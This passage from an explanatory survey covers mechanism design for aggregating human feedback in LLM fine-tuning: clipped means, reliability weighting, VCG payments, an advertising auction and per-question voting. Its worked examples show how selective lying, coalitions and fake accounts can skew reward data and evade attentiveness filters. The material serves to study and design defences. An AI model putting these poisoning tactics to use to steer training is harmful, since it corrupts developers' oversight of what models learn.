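Each voter pulls the score towards their report with a force of 1, and the first term pulls it back towards zero with a force of z/L. A single voter who reports 100 can therefore raise the score only to L. If L is 0.1, it takes 60 people who all report 6 to bring the score to 6. The same limit applies to honest groups and vandals, so the score of an answer about a rare medical condition may stay near zero because few people can judge it.

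Allouah and colleagues also propose a version of the mean. They compute a regularized median, move any report outside an allowed range around it to the nearest edge of that range, and then average the reports. The range widens in proportion to the number of voters, and once it includes every report, the result is the ordinary mean. If all scores lie between −Δ and Δ, this happens by the time there are 8Δ/L voters.

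The table shows the score of image descriptions when 10% of users give them 0.9 and the rest give them −0.05, with L = 0.01 for the clipped mean. The assistant provides descriptions if the score is positive.

| Rule | 100 users | 1,000 users |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| Median | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Mean after trimming 10% at each end | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Clipped mean | −0.025 | 0.045 |

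With more users, the clipped mean gives the blind minority its full weight, which the median never does. But because the clipped mean counts how strongly people feel, a strategic user can gain by exaggerating, just as under an ordinary mean. A hundred vandals who reported 0.9 would have as much influence as a hundred blind users. The limit L applies to each account rather than each person, so someone with ten accounts can shift a score by 10L.

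Allouah and colleagues combine these tools in a voting method called Mehestan. It first puts people's scores on a common scale, since one reviewer's "good" may be another's "excellent". Mehestan recovers voters' common preferences if the voters differ only in how they use the scale, have rated enough of the same items and are numerous enough. The researchers suspect that no rule that limits each voter's influence can recover a preference held by a majority but not by everyone. Because influence is limited, Mehestan also satisfies differential privacy once the developer adds random noise in proportion to L.

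### Weighting users by reliability

All these rules treat a careful user and a careless one alike. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) studies workers who estimate how likely people are to prefer one answer to another, and assumes some are more accurate than others. Under the median, the platform never learns to rely on the most accurate worker, and its average loss doesn't shrink to zero over time, even if everyone is honest.

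Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, try to identify careful users from their choices. They show users two answers from different models, one of which is generally better. If a typical careful person prefers the stronger model's answer with probability μ, they assume that user j picks it with probability

1/2 + ηⱼ × (μ − 1/2),

where ηⱼ is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for someone who clicks at random to 1 for someone fully attentive. An algorithm alternates between estimating each user's attentiveness and estimating how attentiveness varies among users. The developer then trains only on data from users above a chosen threshold.

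The method has no fixed limit on the share of careless users. In the main version, μ comes from outside the group. Cai and Li suggest estimating it from a few tens of comparisons labeled by engineers or language experts, so a careless majority can't redefine what counts as careful, but the experts' taste becomes the standard for everyone else.

Suppose μ is 0.7. Someone who honestly prefers the weaker model's style might pick its answers 70% of the time. The formula would give her an attentiveness of −1, but the lowest value allowed is 0, so the developer discards her data along with the random clicks. The same happens to a careful user who writes in a language that both models handle equally well, because she would pick each model half the time. Cai and Li say a developer can group users or account for their prompts when prompts differ, but that doesn't help someone whose tastes are unusual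 among users who ask about the same things.

A user who lies selectively can easily pass the test. Out of 500 comparisons, she might answer 480 honestly and always reject the stronger model's answer in the 20 that concern her favourite cause. If she would otherwise have picked that model in 14 of those 20, its share of her choices falls from 70% to 67.2%, and her estimated attentiveness is still about 0.86. Cai and Li designed the method to remove careless users, and it does little against people who pay attention but lie about a particular topic.

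A developer could look for inconsistent answers instead, but honest people also give them. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues cite six decades of research in which people answered questions without having a real opinion, or formed one on the spot from the context. They say this is common in judgments about values, so a filter for inconsistency could remove many honest answers to those questions.

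Reliability weights can also give people a new reason to lie. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation* proves this for Hedge, a standard scheme that reduces a worker's weight exponentially as their squared errors add up. Suppose a worker is 70% sure that the first answer is better, and the platform later finds out which one was. At a learning rate of 1, she maximizes her expected weight after one round by reporting about 81%. Because the weight falls exponentially, her expected gain from exaggerating when the first answer is better exceeds her expected loss when it isn't.

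## Payments, costs of lying and voting rules that reward honesty

Hedge rewards exaggeration because of the way it turns errors into weights. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, use a formula that removes this incentive. As in the Hedge example, each labeler reports the probability that the first of two answers is better, and the outcome later shows who was closer. Here the outcome comes from customers, who reveal which answer they prefer once the developer has trained the assistant on the weighted average of the reports and released it. After each round, every labeler's weight changes:

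new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error).

The error is the difference between the reported probability and the customers' verdict, which is 1 for the first answer and 0 for the second. With five labelers and 100 rounds, the α in the paper's main theorem is about 0.12. A labeler who is 70% sure and says so has an expected squared error of 0.21, so she expects to lose 2.5% of her weight. If she claims to be 90% sure, it rises to 0.25 and she expects to lose 3%. Everyone's weight falls, but the most accurate labeler's falls slowest. Over T rounds, the developer's average loss approaches that of the best labeler, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√T.

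The proof assumes that labelers want as much weight as possible and don't care about any particular answer. Under that assumption, Hao and Duan find that even the median rewards lying, because each labeler wants to be the one whose report the developer picks. A user who cares how the assistant behaves doesn't have that motive, but she does have a reason to build up weight through honest reports and then use it to back a false one. In a round of 50 comparisons, one false report raises her average squared error by at most 0.02, which lowers her weight by about a quarter of a percent, and in the last round she loses nothing by lying.

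The proof is also about a labeler's own weight, but her influence depends on her share of the total weight, so her best report can differ slightly from what she believes. If the only other labeler always reports 100%, someone who is 70% sure gets the largest expected share by reporting 69%.

### What accuracy means when tastes differ

The method suits questions whose answers customers will discover, such as whether a program works. On matters of taste, it rewards labelers for predicting what customers like. Suppose each verdict in the example of ten blind users who need image descriptions and ninety other users comes from a customer drawn at random. A blind labeler who reports her own preference, 100% for the description, has an expected squared error of 0.9. If she instead reports 10%, the share of customers who agree with her, the error is 0.09. After 20 rounds of reporting her own preference,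 she would have about an eighth of the weight of a labeler who predicted the majority's taste. Hao and Duan avoid this conflict by assuming that each labeler's own preference is also their belief about the verdict.

Their simulations don't test the assumption, because they drew both the labelers' preferences and the verdicts at random.

Coalitions and fake accounts can also get around the method. Someone who runs ten accurate accounts has ten times the weight of someone with one, and a group of customers can supply verdicts that make its own labelers look accurate. A liar could also gain influence by opening a new account if the developer gave every newcomer the original starting weight. An honest labeler who is always 70% sure keeps only about 8% of that weight after 100 rounds, so the new account would outweigh hers by about thirteen to one.

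When users want different things, the developer can't use later events to check who was right. But the developer can still estimate how much worse off each person's report made the others, and charge that person for it.

### Charging users for the losses they cause

The standard way to reward honesty with payments is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which three economists developed between 1961 and 1973. Suppose the lawyer, the publicist and the engineer each report how much each style of their shared writing assistant is worth to them in dollars a month.

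| | Formal | Friendly | Terse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Publicist | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Engineer | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 13 | 11 | 9 |

The developer picks the style with the highest total, which is formal, and charges each user

payment = (the others' best total if this user were absent) − (the others' total under the chosen style).

Without the lawyer, the assistant would be terse, which is worth 9 to the engineer and the publicist. They get 3 from the formal style, so the lawyer pays 6. Without the engineer, the assistant would be friendly, which is worth 11 to the lawyer and the publicist. They get 10 from the formal style, so the engineer pays 1. The publicist's report doesn't change the style, so she pays nothing.

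The publicist could get the friendly style by claiming that it is worth 10 to her, which would raise its total to 14. Without payments, she would gain 7. Under VCG, she would have to pay 9, because the other two would get 4 from the friendly style instead of 13. She would end up 2 worse off than if she had been honest.

This works for any numbers. A user's payoff is her own value for the chosen style plus the others' reported total, minus an amount that her report can't affect. The developer picks the style with the highest reported total, so if she reports honestly, the developer maximises the same sum she wants to maximise. The impossibility theorem doesn't apply because it covers only rules without payments.

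### Several groups paying for one model

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, apply this idea to groups that share the cost of fine-tuning, such as departments of a company or hospitals in the same city. Each group reports its size and a reward model that scores possible answers. The developer then looks for the assistant that maximises

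(sum over groups of size × average reward) − (penalty for moving away from the initial model).

Without payments, a group can gain by misreporting under very mild conditions. If it values at least two answers differently and gives every answer some positive value, it can always gain by marking down its least favourite answer, whatever the other groups report. If it gives some answers no value, it can still gain by lying if a further condition holds, which Sun and colleagues argue is very likely.

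The payment follows the VCG formula, with the penalty treated like one more participant. Sun and colleagues prove that each group then does best by reporting both its size and its preferences honestly. If the developer measures a group's rewards with an error of up to ε per answer, a group of w members can gain at most 2wε by misreporting its preferences. The proof applies only to objectives that add up separate contributions, so it doesn't cover MaxMin-RLHF, which protects the worst-off group.

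Their two experiments used Llama-2 7B, an open model from Meta. In one, the first group wanted a harmless assistant and the second wanted a funny one. In the other, the two groups wanted different qualities in summaries of Reddit posts. The groups had three and seven members, five each, or seven and three. To save computing time, the researchers trained a separate language model with each group's reward model, blended the two language models in different proportions and chose among the blends.

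They tried two lies. A group could overstate its size, which requires no knowledge of the other group. It could also report

k × its own reward − (k − 1) × the other group's reward,

with k above 1, and so pretend to dislike whatever the other group liked. The labeler who invented a dislike of the second feature, in an earlier example, used much the same trick. Both lies gave the liar a model it valued more, and in every case the payments outweighed the gain. The result with payments is unsurprising, because the logic of VCG covers a choice from any fixed list of models. The more useful finding is that such crude lies work on real reward models.

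Computing the payments is expensive because the developer needs to know which model it would have trained without each group, so ten groups require ten extra training runs. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The developer could use versions saved during the main run, which requires no extra training but weakens the guarantee that honesty is optimal. It could also stop the extra runs early, which keeps honesty optimal but may produce negative bills. Neither shortcut would make it practical to bill a million users individually.

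### Advertisers bidding for influence

A developer can avoid retraining by applying payments to single replies. Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024), in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*, designed an auction called MOSAIC for advertisers who want to influence what an assistant tells a user. A language model writes M candidate replies, and each advertiser reports how much it values each one. The auction then picks a reply at random, with a probability proportional to

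exp(advertisers' total value / τ) × (probability under the reference model / probability under the model that wrote it).

The reference model is the assistant without advertising, and a higher τ keeps the result closer to it. As M grows, the choice approaches the best possible compromise between the advertisers and the reference model.

Soumalias and colleagues reject ordinary VCG because it requires the exact optimum, which nobody can compute over all possible replies. If the developer uses a reply that is good but not optimal, lying may again be profitable. They use Rochet payments instead, which make honesty the best strategy however few candidate replies are considered. Suppose two candidates are equally likely without bids, and only one mentions MusicMastery, a company that sells online lessons. The company values the mention at 1, τ is 1, and a bid of zero costs nothing. If the company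 bids honestly, the mention appears 73% of the time for a payment of 0.11, a net gain of 0.62. If it claims a value of 3, the mention appears 95% of the time, but the payment rises to 0.50 and the net gain falls to 0.45.

If MusicMastery registers a second account and bids 1 from each, the mention appears 88% of the time and the two payments add up to 0.13. Its net gain rises to 0.75, even though both bids equal its true value.

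The person who asked the question doesn't bid, and their interests count only through closeness to the reference model. MOSAIC therefore keeps advertisers honest with the platform but doesn't ensure that the assistant is honest with its users. In the paper's example, an advertiser called InstaTune sells musical instruments, but the combined reply recommends its apps, software and games.

### Wealth, collusion and people who won't pay

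How much people offer to pay depends on their wealth as well as how much they care. Fickinger and colleagues raise this objection to voting systems in which people pay to express strong preferences, and it applies to the assistant that helps students apply to college. If 80 wealthier students would each pay $1 to leave out the Pell Grant, and 20 poorer students could each pay at most $3 to keep it in, honest reports give totals of $80 and $60, so the assistant leaves it out. A developer could give users equal numbers of credits instead of charging money, but credits deter lying only if users have something else to spend them on. The objection is weaker for the hospitals and departments that Sun and colleagues have in mind, because they have budgets for such services.

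Users can also easily defeat VCG by colluding. Suppose the publicist and the engineer each claim that the terse style is worth 20 to them. Its total is then 40, and it would win even if either of them were absent, so neither pays anything. The engineer's payoff rises from 2 to 6 and the publicist's from 0 to 3, while the group's total value falls from 13 to 9. The engineer risks a loss, because if the publicist reports honestly, the engineer has to pay 8 for a style worth 6 to him.

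The publicist can do even better alone with a fake account. If she claims from both accounts that the friendly style is worth 20, it wins, neither account pays anything, and she gets the full 7. Sun and colleagues' guarantee covers a group that overstates its size, but not one that registers as two groups or makes a deal with another group.

Many people would refuse to pay for giving feedback, although in theory an honest user under VCG never does worse by taking part than by staying silent. The lawyer gains 4 by taking part, whereas if she stays silent she gets the terse style, which is worthless to her. But with a million users, one person's report rarely changes much, so most bills would be smaller than the cost of sending them. Hao and Duan say they avoid payments because billing is complicated.

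A developer could lower the bills by giving a discount to everyone who gives feedback. Sun and colleagues prove that, for commonly used penalties, the only change a developer can make to a group's bill without giving the group a reason to lie is to add or subtract an amount that doesn't depend on that group's report. A flat discount meets this condition, but it also rewards people for opening more accounts.

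### Lies that cost the liar something

Lying can be expensive without any bill if a false report has bad consequences for the person who sends it. Fickinger and colleagues call a mechanism "collegial" if people teach the system through work that matters to them. Each demonstrator then tries to maximise

β × (reward from their own demonstration) + (expected reward from the robot's later behaviour),

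where β is how much the direct results of the demonstration matter compared with what the robot does. When β is 0, people choose demonstrations only for their effect on the robot. As β grows, a misleading demonstration becomes a more expensive piece of bad work.

The paper's main condition applies when the reward for each step is a whole number between 0 and M. According to the paper, if β is greater than M, nobody has a reason to mislead the robot under any aggregation rule. Any dishonest demonstration loses at least one unit of reward, which lowers the demonstrator's payoff by at least β, and the robot supposedly can't make up for more than M.

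That reasoning is correct when the robot takes a single step. But on a longer route, the robot can earn the person up to M at every step. If M is 10, β is 11 and the route has two steps, a person can lose 11 by demonstrating one slightly worse step and gain up to 20 from the robot. To guarantee honesty under every rule, β has to exceed M times the number of steps.

For rewards that aren't whole numbers, M has to be divided by the smallest gap between the best reward and any lower one. If the best action is worth 1 and the next best 0.99, the threshold is 100 even for a single step.

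Smaller losses from lying also discourage it. In the earlier plurality vote among three levers, a third of possible payoffs gave a person some reason to misreport when β = 0. Fickinger and colleagues show that β = 1 cuts the share to a ninth. The person who valued the levers at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 now does better by being honest if the other two people pull the second and third levers. Pulling the first lever gives her 0.5 from her own pull and 0.33 on average from the robot's, or 0.83 in total, while pulling the second gives her 0.4 from each, or 0.8.

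The same geometry gives a share of 1/(3(2β + 1)) for any β. The share falls to 1/63 when β is 10 but never reaches zero, because someone with two almost equal favourites loses almost nothing by switching between them.

In a small gridworld with one honest and one strategic person, the strategic person became honest once β passed about 100, and social welfare rose considerably. The solver weighs β against a squared distance between feature counts, so this threshold depends on how the features are scaled and isn't comparable with the other numbers.

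### Does this work only when the assistant hardly matters?

Taken literally, the condition is very demanding, because it requires people to care more about their own demonstrations than about anything the assistant might do afterwards. For someone who spends an hour teaching an assistant and then uses it for a thousand hours, β is closer to 0.001.

The condition is so strict because it has to hold under every rule, including one that lets a single demonstration decide everything. If each report has little influence, a small cost of lying is enough to keep users honest. When a capped mean combines a million reports on a scale of 0 to 10, one person can gain at most about 0.00001 points by misreporting. A programmer who rejects a good suggestion from Cursor and types the code herself probably loses more than that, even if she cares a great deal about how the tool behaves.

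Coalitions weaken this protection. If 10,000 of the million users coordinate, they can move the mean by up to 0.1 points, while each member bears only the cost of their own lie. If that cost is 0.001, every member benefits from the agreement. But each would benefit more by being honest while the others lie, so the coalition needs a way to enforce the agreement.

Fake accounts help a liar less than they do under VCG, because ten accounts require ten pieces of bad work. But the liar can avoid being harmed by the bad work by doing it where it has no consequences. For example, a programmer could open an empty project and have a script reject suggestions all night. So the remark by Fickinger and colleagues about reading Tay's lessons from work accounts depends on the accounts being real and in real use.

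The robot also learns too little from honest work, which shows only what each person likes best. Fickinger and colleagues propose a second mechanism, in which the robot works alongside people and carries out an action for a person only if that person hasn't chosen it before. People have to move on to their second and third choices, and they start with their favourites because they prefer earlier rewards and the robot may stop at any round. An action chosen in round t earns 1/t points. The robot eventually picks an action, half the time at random and otherwise with a probability proportional to the action's points.

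With M actions, the best possible welfare divided by the mechanism's expected welfare grows no faster than √(M log M). In the earlier example of two people with opposite favourites and a shared compromise, the compromise wins about 30% of the time. Picking one of the three options at random would select it slightly more often, but random dictatorship would never select it.

### A separate vote on every question

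Wojtowicz and colleagues do without payments and costs. Their exception to the impossibility theorem, a separate vote on each two-way question, comes from a more general framework in which a person's value for an answer is a weighted sum of its features. The framework summarises the assistant's entire behaviour as a single list of numbers, its impact:

impact = average over questions of (features of the first answer − features of the second) × (probability of giving the first − 1/2).

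A person's welfare, relative to what it would be under an assistant that tosses a coin on every question, is the sum of their weights, each multiplied by the matching number in the impact. Researchers can therefore compare assistants without looking at the models' parameters.

For example, an assistant might face two questions equally often. The first answer to one question is two units more detailed than the second, and the first answer to the other question is two units warmer than the second. The impact then has two numbers, each between −1/2 and 1/2. Ana's weights are 3 for detail and 1 for warmth, and Ben's are −1 and 2.

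| Who decides | Impact (detail, warmth) | Ana | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | (1/2, 1/2) | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Ben | (−1/2, 1/2) | −1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| One of them, drawn at random | (0, 1/2) on average | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

A developer doesn't have to train a model for each person and draw one. A single model that tosses a coin on the first question and gives the warmer answer to the second has the same average impact as the random draw, and gives Ana and Ben the same expected welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that such a model exists for any group, or that one can come as close as desired. (The second case applies here, because a model of this kind never gives an answer with a probability of exactly 1.)

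Random dictatorship is one of many strategyproof rules in this setting. The developer can also hold a separate vote on each question under any monotone rule, where an extra vote for an answer never makes that answer less likely to be chosen. The rule can be a simple majority, a two-thirds majority or a weighted vote with weights fixed in advance. A false vote never helps the person who casts it, because each person's total welfare is the sum of their welfare on each question.

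Adding up welfare in this way drops the premise of Gibbard's theorem that people can rank outcomes in any order. With two questions, the assistant has four possible patterns of behaviour, which people could rank in 24 ways without ties. Only 8 of those rankings are possible if welfare has to be a sum over the two questions. With three questions, only 96 of 40,320 are possible. The missing rankings include any in which the preferred answer to one question depends on the answer to another, as can happen with helpfulness and harmlessness. A chatbot also chooses among far more than two replies to each prompt, so the result fits a moderation tool that approves or rejects posts better.

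The result doesn't apply to ordinary RLHF if labelers' choices are inconsistent. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that every labeler then gains by exaggerating how strongly she feels, and that the more she exaggerates, the more she gains. A developer could remove this incentive by fitting each labeler's preferences separately and counting only which answer each one prefers.

### The price on real preferences

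The table shows the share of the best possible welfare that random dictatorship lost in each of the four datasets Wojtowicz and colleagues used. It also gives the average gap between the percentages of people on each side of a question, and how often the model of each person correctly predicted choices that weren't used to fit it.

| Choices about | Welfare lost | Average gap between the sides | Choices predicted |
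|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 66 points | 87.8% |
| Language model answers | 26.0% | 60 points | 74.5% |
| Food distribution | 31.0% | 52 points | 79.5% |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 41 points | 60.1% |

The random draw loses less when people agree more. If everyone felt equally strongly and the gap were the same on every question, the loss would be 100% minus the gap, or 40% for language model answers. The actual loss is smaller, probably because the group has the most to gain on the questions where it agrees. Majority voting on each question is just as strategyproof and would lose nothing in that simple case, but the comparison doesn't include it.

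The trolley figure is the least reliable, since the model behind it predicted new choices only slightly better than chance. The researchers also checked whether adding squared features would change their conclusions. These features clearly improved predictions only for kidney allocation, where leaving them out reduced welfare by about 1%. But this check covers only how people value a single answer. The proof of honesty also assumes that people's preferences about one question don't depend on the answer to another, which the check doesn't test.

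Giving up a quarter of the possible welfare makes sense only if lying would do more damage than that. In the first version of their paper, Wojtowicz and colleagues wrote that misreporting wasn't yet a major issue for chatbots, but would probably become one as algorithms make more consequential decisions.

They also propose maximising total welfare while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. In the data on language model answers, this protected the people whom the other methods harmed, but lowered the average somewhat. The method relies on how strongly people say they feel, so it can reward lying. Suppose the developer promises Ana and Ben that neither will do worse than under coin tosses. If both are honest, the assistant gives detailed and warm answers, and Ben gets 0.5. If Ben instead reports weights of −2 and 1, he appears to fall below the minimum, and the developer has to halve the impact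 on detail. Ben then gets 0.75, and Ana drops from 2 to 1.25.

Coalitions can exploit separate votes by trading them, as the lawyer and the publicist did with legal warnings and emoji. The trade also works under random dictatorship. If the two support each other's feature, each feature's chance rises from one third to two thirds, and each woman gains 1.33 on average. Creating fake accounts is a simpler way to cheat, because each one adds a vote on every question or, under random dictatorship, another chance of being drawn. A developer can fix the total weight of a list of people in advance, but only if it knows who they are.
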